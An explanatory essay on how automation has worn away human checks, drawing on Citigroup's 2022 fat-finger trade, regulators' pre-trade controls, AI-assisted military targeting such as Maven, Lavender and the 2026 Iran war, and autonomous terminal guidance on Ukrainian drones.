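Even so, the main index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling.

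### Why the approval did nothing

Neither notice suggests that the trader was unusually careless. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk, explaining a smaller mishap, had told the firm that the warning box often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody in the European business monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Citigroup therefore had no way to tell considered overrides from reflexive ones, and approval prompts in coding tools raise the same problem.

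The people assigned to watch the trading did no better. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The desk's staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other trading desks to find out why it was falling. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the selling ended, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

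The trader who had clicked through 711 warnings also caught the error. At 9:07 they opened a risk screen to check a colleague's work, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion. The screen showed a negative position of $800 million and growing. They went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the sale at 9:10:30. This is only one case, but it is some evidence for showing reviewers the result of an action instead of a list of the rules it breaks.

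Citigroup's limits also had gaps, and people had created most of them. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but nobody had installed the block in London, where it would have cancelled the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since. Traders in another part of the business changed a limit on the size of automated quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 of those changes raised the limit.

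A limit can also be disabled by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some risk checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug then disabled further checks, including the one for duplicate orders. In May 2021 the router sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff didn't notice because the control that would have alerted them was also off. The exchange found the problem. At Knight, too, a change to one part of the router had disabled a safeguard in another without anyone noticing.

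Citigroup repaired the gaps behind the 2022 error within eleven days. It installed a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%.

### What regulators put back

European law is more detailed than the American rule. The MiFID II directive and its technical standards have applied to algorithmic trading since 2018, and Britain kept these requirements after leaving the European Union. The requirements are much like the checks that trading had lost.

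Before it sends an order, a firm has to apply limits on the order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages the firm sends, and on how often an algorithm can repeat itself. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, states in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a block does not count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, as Knight's lost counter used to do.

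The firm must have a *kill switch* that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. ESMA wants a firm that uses someone else's algorithm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, however, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its router.

Firms also have to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. They have to show in a stress test that their systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. During trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team have to watch for signs of trouble.

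European rules require a person designated by senior management to authorise each new system or substantial update, and US rules require the chief executive to certify the firm's controls once a year. But Knight's certificate shows that signing can become as automatic as clicking "OK".

ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic when a computer determines the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out. On this reading, firms cannot escape these rules by having a trader approve every order.

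### How well the rebuilt checks work

Citigroup's case is the clearest evidence that fixed limits help. Its initial error was far larger than Knight's, but its unwanted trades were about a fifth the size of Knight's and its loss about a tenth. Some of that difference came from Citigroup's slow algorithm, and comparing two accidents at different firms gives only weak evidence. Public cases also understate how well limits work, because an order that a limit stops usually doesn't make the news. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers, and publishing those figures would help show how well limits work.

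Regulators have found trading limits broadly in place but weaknesses in how some firms manage them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some had no clear owner for those controls, some tested their algorithms on too narrow a range of conditions, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge anyone. ESMA's wider review in 2024, prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, concluded that most firms had built limits into their trading but that their practices were "not always robust".

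To keep traders from dismissing warnings unread, ESMA recommends requiring an active step to override them, such as retyping the order details. This restores a little of the delay that software had removed. It would probably have helped at Citigroup, where retyping 58 million might have drawn the trader's attention to the number being in the wrong field. But traders who see warnings all day may learn to retype without thinking too.

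The rebuilt checks do not cover the kind of failure that caused the crash of May 2010. Pre-trade limits are meant to catch orders that a firm did not intend to send or cannot afford. The fund company that sold $4.1 billion of futures that afternoon intended to sell them, and a limit high enough for its normal business might well have allowed the selling program to run. No rule of this kind covers the combined effect of many firms sending sensible orders at the same time.

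### AI agents that trade

Regulators have so far mostly applied these existing rules to AI. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA notes that some firms use AI to generate trading signals that conventional algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. It asks firms to account for the risks of these signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list is subject to annual review.

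In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, suggested in its December 2025 annual report that firms consider defining how humans will stay in the loop, logging what AI agents do and restricting what they can do, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The following month, the FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote in a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that brokers were beginning to explore agents, including ones that devise strategies and execute trades. He added that the post created no new requirements and that existing rules apply whatever the technology.

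By the summer of 2026, some retail brokers had begun letting AI agents trade autonomously for customers, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). In a letter to the SEC that June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and six other members of Congress asked whether the agency had required or recommended limits on funds and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked what liability an AI developer bears when its agent trades for someone. The agenda for a CFTC public forum on 28 October included whether and how the agency's own rules apply to autonomous agents, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

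The market access rule should carry over fairly well to AI agents in one respect, because a limit on order size works the same way whether a person, an algorithm or an AI agent produced the order. The rule protects the broker and the market better than it protects the customer. A credit limit can stop an agent from spending money its owner does not have, but the agent could still lose everything the owner does have through many small, valid trades.

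## Air strikes, from named individuals to lists made by software

At Citigroup, fixed limits stopped most of an order that a person had approved. Armed forces have some fixed limits too, such as lists of schools and hospitals that nobody may attack, but they rely mainly on people to refuse a bad target. Those people work along what soldiers call the kill chain, which American doctrine divides into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, fire, and assess the result. Much of the human labour went into the steps before firing, and since 2017 software has taken over more and more of it. Public debate tends to concentrate instead on firing, and on weapons that might fire without an operator.

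### The people around a Predator

The US Air Force first fired a missile from a Predator drone in a test in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by that autumn. Predators had no crew on board, but in 2011 the Air Force estimated that keeping one in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, several of whom could stop a strike.

| Person | Part in the strike | What the person could refuse to do |
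|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone by satellite link and releases the missile | Fire on an unclear or unlawful order |
| Sensor operator | Aims the camera and the laser that guides the missile | Keep the laser on the target if, say, a child walks into view |
| Image analysts | Watch the video, often from another base, and report who is there | Confirm that this is the person they are looking for |
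| Military lawyer | Advises the commander on the law of war | Call the strike lawful, though the commander decides |
| Commander | Weighs the target's military value against the expected civilian deaths | Approve the strike, or approve it yet |

Early armed drones gave people more time to check a target. A fighter pilot might have had minutes over it, but a Predator could circle for most of a day. Several Predators in relay could watch a house for weeks while analysts recorded who came and went and waited for the family to leave.

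The same work limited how many people the United States could attack. Analysts had to identify each person, gather evidence against him and locate him, and then officials had to agree. The journalists Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in 2012 that President Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia. His approval was designed as a check, whereas the work of preparing each case only happened to act as one.

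### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

In November 2002 a CIA Predator drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected of helping to plan the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. Officials later called attacks on known individuals "personality strikes". By 2008 the CIA was also carrying out "signature strikes" in Pakistan against men whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern, such as training at a suspected camp or driving in an armed convoy towards the Afghan border.

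Pilots, analysts and commanders remained in the loop for signature strikes, but they needed to know less about the people they were targeting. When the target is a known man, his file might describe him as fifty, with a limp. An analyst then has a reason to object if the man on the screen is young and runs up stairs, or if somebody heard the wanted man on a telephone in another city an hour ago. In a signature strike there may be no such file. The main evidence is the behaviour on the screen, and a wedding party with rifles can look much like a group of fighters.

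Strikes on unidentified people were also harder to review afterwards, because investigators can hardly establish whether a missile killed the right man if nobody had named the target. According to Becker and Shane, the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

Signature strikes have a serious defence. The law of war has never required soldiers to know the names of the enemy fighters they shoot at. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, has written that the intelligence behind these strikes came from many sources and had been gathered over a long time. Even so, in January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, the CIA attacked a compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan and killed two hostages nobody had detected there, the American Warren Weinstein and the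 Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. More hours of aerial video would not necessarily have shown who was indoors.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American forces were looking for a second attacker, who they believed would use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one around the city for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, which the people watching mistook for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone crew fired one missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

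The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, at first called it a "righteous strike". Journalists then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, and on 17 September the Pentagon admitted the mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the official review that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. In Said's view, the child was easy to miss in real time, but someone looking for one could have seen it.

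People, not software, chose Ahmadi's car, and many others in the chain had the power to object. But most of them were watching the same video with the same warning about a white Corolla in mind. When reviewers share a mistaken assumption, adding more of them does little to catch more errors. Said therefore recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including people whose job would be to challenge the prevailing view. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the strike, but it adopted this recommendation in a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which also created a centre for civilian protection.

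### Project Maven

By the mid-2010s, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to train software to recognise people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* how the data-analysis company Palantir then took a leading role.

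Maven soon affected strikes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A human approved the strike, but nobody would have considered that vehicle without the software.

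Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. But earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new rules. The figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm there.

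Half of the programme was about recognising objects in video. The other half became the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that shows drone video, satellite images, radar signals and text reports on one screen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

A planned target passes through six stages (Defense One, 2026), which show what those people used to do. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven compresses some of this work, though Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. Many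 of the 2,000 must have spent their time copying and forwarding information. But anyone who handles a file can also notice something odd in it, and a team of 20 has fewer people to notice and much less time for each file.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military went further in using software to propose targets. Its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings to strike. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, infers from published descriptions that Gospel looks for places that appear repeatedly in intelligence about a militant. A satellite image, an informant's report and a phone's location might all point to the same house, which Elliott notes will often be the militant's family home.

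In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until that January, said its analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system had produced 100 in one day. He said the military attacked half of the new targets.

The other system, Lavender, evaluates people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name. By their account it worked roughly as follows:

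1. Intelligence staff gave the software data on known militants, from which it learned their typical characteristics. According to Fortune (2024), the data also included some civil defence workers.
2. The software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, depending on how many of those characteristics the person had.
3. Officers set a cut-off, and everybody above it became a potential target. The list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point.
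4. An officer reviewed each name before authorising a strike.
5. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted the military when they came home.

The length of a list like this depends on where officers set the cut-off, and lowering it can add thousands of names. Lavender named every target, but it shared a problem with signature strikes, because the evidence against each person was still a pattern.

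Abraham reported that the military began relying on the lists about two weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. After that, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone (Abraham's report, summarised in Longreads, 2024). One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that the person was male, since the armed groups' fighters are men and a woman's name indicated a mistake.

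### Twenty seconds or an hour

If officers had reviewed all 37,000 people on the list, the work would have taken:

| Time for each person | Total time | One reviewer, 8 hours a day | Twenty reviewers, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | 26 days | Just over a day |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 4,625 days, or more than 12 years | 231 days |

Not everyone on the list came up for a strike, so the real workload was smaller. But an hour is a short time to decide whether to kill someone in their home, and even at an hour per person, twenty reviewers would have needed almost eight months to get through the list. A commander who wanted to use most of the list within weeks would have had to hire hundreds of reviewers or accept very short reviews.

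An error rate of one in ten would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants, even by the military's own broad definition. Checking a person's sex can't catch a man the software marked by mistake. Suppose 185 of the 3,700 were women, and the reviewers rejected the women and nobody else. They would catch 5% of the mistakes and approve 99.5% of the names.

Software removed the limit set by how many targets analysts could produce. When a team needed a year to find 50, the people who approved targets had about a week for each one, though no rule guaranteed them that time. Once software began to supply targets by the hundred or the thousand, people still had to approve them but had far less time for each.

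One officer had noticed that human work limited the number of strikes, and he saw this as the problem to solve. The ten seconds that stock exchanges lost had drawn no such attention. In 2021, under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", he published a book on humans and machines working together. In it he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them, according to the opening of Abraham's report, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Lavender’*. Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

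### How far to trust the account

Israel's military disputes much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies it is a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently, and it rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, say the software is used at a very preliminary stage of targeting, and that lawyers and more senior officers examine its suggestions afterwards. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back.

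Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the officers who spoke to Abraham are anonymous and Fortune could not verify their claims. The officers may also have described only what particular units did in particular weeks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the reported facts contentious but treats the number of targets struck as evidence that people were not analysing each one thoroughly.

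Elliott finds the two accounts partly compatible. Israel's military describes what the tools are for and how officers are supposed to use them, while the anonymous officers describe what happened under pressure. He notes that the military does not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. The military says it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available for targeting at any moment. If every target had gone to one of them and they had taken no breaks, they would have had about 17 minutes for each. He thinks diligent review at that pace is implausible.

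A former military lawyer named Cox objected strongly in the comments under the article. He wrote that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target and often can't provide one in a large war. He also warned against trusting anonymous sources. Cox had reviewed thousands of targets himself, and his objections had several times averted strikes that would have killed civilians, which is useful evidence about careful review. The main evidence that the Israeli officers were less careful is that they reportedly took 20 seconds over a target and checked a single fact.

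Some specialists think command policy mattered more than the software. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to Abraham's report, officials lowered the standard for deciding whom the military could kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. RUSI gives the alleged figures as 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. It also reports a claim that the military stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants, which would have eliminated the review after those strikes. It concludes that human choices alone are to blame for failures.

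The policy probably explains more of the deaths per strike than the software does. People decided to accept 15 dead neighbours for one junior fighter and to treat a 10% error rate as good enough. But analysts producing 50 targets a year could not have supplied 37,000 names, and software made it possible to apply the policy on that scale.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer. The first day's rate, about 42 targets an hour, was higher than Israel's at the start of the war in Gaza. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said the opening assault was nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003.

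In March Cooper said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). His spokesman, quoted in a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review carried, said AI did the first screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verifying it.

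The Maven Smart System was central to this. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that it combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack and with what munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Accounts differ on how far AI also chose the targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model included in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but points intelligence officers to places of interest. Many of the targets were fixed sites that people had put on lists years before the war.

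Brennan cites an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time it took intelligence about threats to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. But Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators had very little time to make sure targets were legitimate. He also thought leaders had mistaken the number of strikes for progress towards winning. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in November.

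AI can also add false information to the intelligence that people are meant to check. In the spring, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it. The report was false, and somebody had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

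More armed forces are adopting such tools. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that more than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026. NATO bought a version for its own military command in 2025. Brennan writes that Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Adversaries can also use commercial models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

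### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

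The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 it was walled off and turned into a school, but it remained in the American target database. In RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former defence official says this can happen because specialists designate targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, and then may not look at them again until somebody considers a strike.

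People had several chances to correct the entry. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites a CNN report in which sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings before the war to verify old intelligence again. Human reviewers would normally also look at a planned target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Without older images to compare, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

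Albergotti's sources therefore blamed people. They argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images and an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials gave *The New York Times* a similar explanation in March. But by September, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg had reported that an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike to old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan describes the military's civilian-protection office as "gutted". The Pentagon had strengthened this kind of safeguard after the Kabul strike.

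These explanations can both be true. People put the building on the list long before Maven existed. But some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to an American report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If that account is right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not believe it was providing. The account does not fit easily with CNN's report that the targeting platform did contain warnings, unless those were too general for anyone to connect with this building.

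The review after the strike also faltered. Analysts would almost always begin a broad assessment of all the imagery and intelligence immediately after a strike this important, but as of early July nobody had ordered one, according to Egypt Independent. A separate investigation interviewed service members. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this kind of follow-up matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because without it nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon presented its main findings on the Kabul strike within ten weeks, but it had released none on the Minab strike after nearly nine months.

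## Drones that finish an attack without an operator

The strike on Minab went wrong early in the kill chain, where people and software decide what to hit. Some small attack drones now automate the end of the chain, flying the last stretch by themselves towards a target that a pilot picked moments earlier. Designers added this function because jamming kept cutting the link between pilot and drone. But once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

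### Why pilots lose the drone near the target

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry a camera and explosives. The pilot watches the camera's video through goggles and steers the drone into the target. The video and steering commands usually travel by radio.

Both signals are least reliable at the end of the flight. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot. Jammers, which drown out radio signals with noise, also tend to be near likely targets. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Directional aerials and changing frequency help, but the pilot's disadvantage grows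 as the drone approaches the jammer.

Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the picture is still clear. The drone then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if it loses its link to the pilot. By March 2025, the distance at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

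A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36 seconds. During that time, the pilot is on the loop and can still steer the drone away if the link holds, but is out of the loop if it fails. A longer lock makes a hit more likely, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to stop the attack.

A lost signal used to end most attacks, because a drone without a pilot drifted off or crashed. With terminal guidance, the drone continues the attack unless the pilot can send a command to stop it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions, but they need a working link to do so, and the software is meant for situations where the link has failed.

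Those seconds can matter because a target may try to surrender. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian dron​e that he wanted to give up. Its operators stopped attacking and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. The law of war forbids attacking someone who is surrendering, and the operators were watching and could act on his signal.

The pilot's chance to break off an attack was an incidental check that existed because somebody had to steer the drone. Engineers removed it as a side effect of trying to fix a weak radio signal. Ukraine had no rule that might have made them stop and discuss the change. According to CSIS, the country had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and the technology developed without a written strategy.

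### What the operator still decides

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a person. Other functions take over more.

| What the software does | What the operator still decides | Last moment to stop an attack | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the drone stable | Everything else | Impact, if the link holds | Standard |
| Holds a target the pilot has marked | Whether to attack, and what | When the link fails | In use |
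| Marks likely targets on the screen | Which of them to attack | When the link fails | Routine |
| Chooses a target in a set area | Where and when to launch, and what counts as a target | Launch, if there is no link | Disputed |
| Divides targets among several drones | The mission, and perhaps each attack | Depends on the link and the number of drones | Small trials as of March 2025 |

With target recognition software, the operator still chooses the target. But a tired operator may attack an object mainly because the software has drawn a box around it, and may never consider one the software missed. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Lavender and Maven.

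When software chooses the target, the operator approves a category instead of a particular object. For example, the operator might tell a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley within the next half hour. The operator has to judge beforehand who might drive through the valley and whether the software could mistake a school bus for a tank. Officials made similar judgments when they approved signature strikes, which targeted people based on patterns of behaviour.

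When several drones attack together, a single operator has less time to watch each one. Suppose ten drones begin a 36-second final approach at the same time, each towards a different target. Even with ten perfect links, an operator who divides the time equally has 3.6 seconds to look at each target.

### Harpy and the Kargu-2

Weapons that pick their own targets existed before the current war. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. It detects enemy radar and dives at the source. Its crew decides where and when to launch it and which radars it should target, but nobody approves the individual attack after that.

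The Harpy caused little public alarm, probably because a military radar is an unusually easy target to define. It broadcasts a recognisable signal, and few civilian objects emit a similar one. But the Harpy cannot detect whether the radar stands beside a hospital. The manufacturer's later Harop added a human check. Its camera and data link let an operator watch the approach and abort the attack.

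The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, became much better known. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there the previous year, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued retreating troops commanded by Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked the retreating troops, and that such systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

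The passage is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of the embargo. Many newspapers also took it to describe the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. But the panel described what the weapons could do and gave no details of any particular attack, so the passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target there without an operator or killed anybody. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and his account conflicts with the panel's description of how the weapon was programmed, but the panel published no evidence that would show who was right.

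### Ukraine in 2026

Drones now carry out most strikes in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the summer of 2026, puts their share at about 80% of strike missions on both sides. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the share at more than 95% that September. Both figures include drones that people steer all the way to the target, so neither measures autonomy.

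The word "unmanned" causes similar confusion. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely. CSIS estimates that a typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander who decides whether to attack.

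Target recognition and help with navigation are now routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. In September, the Ukrainian news agency УНН similarly reported that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, 2026).

Evidence of weapons that carry out an entire attack themselves is weaker. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later in the same paper it writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which examines the wrecks. Components can show that a drone is able to choose a target, but rarely whether it did so on a given flight.

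Reliable counts are also scarce. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Ukraine had published no target for 2025, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought that year, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025).

A better documented change keeps the pilot in control. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard trailed a fibre-optic cable by September 2026, up from about a fifth. A cable has no radio signal to jam. It adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, but the pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn away until the last moment. Designers could therefore get around jamming without giving up the chance to abort. They could use a cable instead of having the drone finish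 the attack without an operator, and the cable is the more common solution in the National Guard.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit would need an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

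The same study also describes these drones as three to four times more likely to succeed, which matches only the upper end of the older range, since going from 10% to 80% would be an eightfold gain. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, instead reports that AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%, a 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement.

The two accounts agree fairly well about drones with guidance but disagree about drones without it. Differences in pilot skill, jamming and type of target could all explain the disagreement. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. In its account, a "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target rather than on a particular point. An independent test would compare drones with and without guidance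 against similar targets under similar jamming, counting every launch. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that guidance helps a lot under jamming, and to treat any exact multiple for the improvement as a claim by interested parties.

### The arguments for and against

Ukraine wants autonomous drones first of all to keep its soldiers alive. Russia has many more soldiers, and Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim was to replace people in direct combat. Autonomy also lets more soldiers use drones, because flying them takes less skill. Training on the autonomous functions takes between half an hour and a day. Richer armed forces also want to protect their people. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two, according to CSIS.

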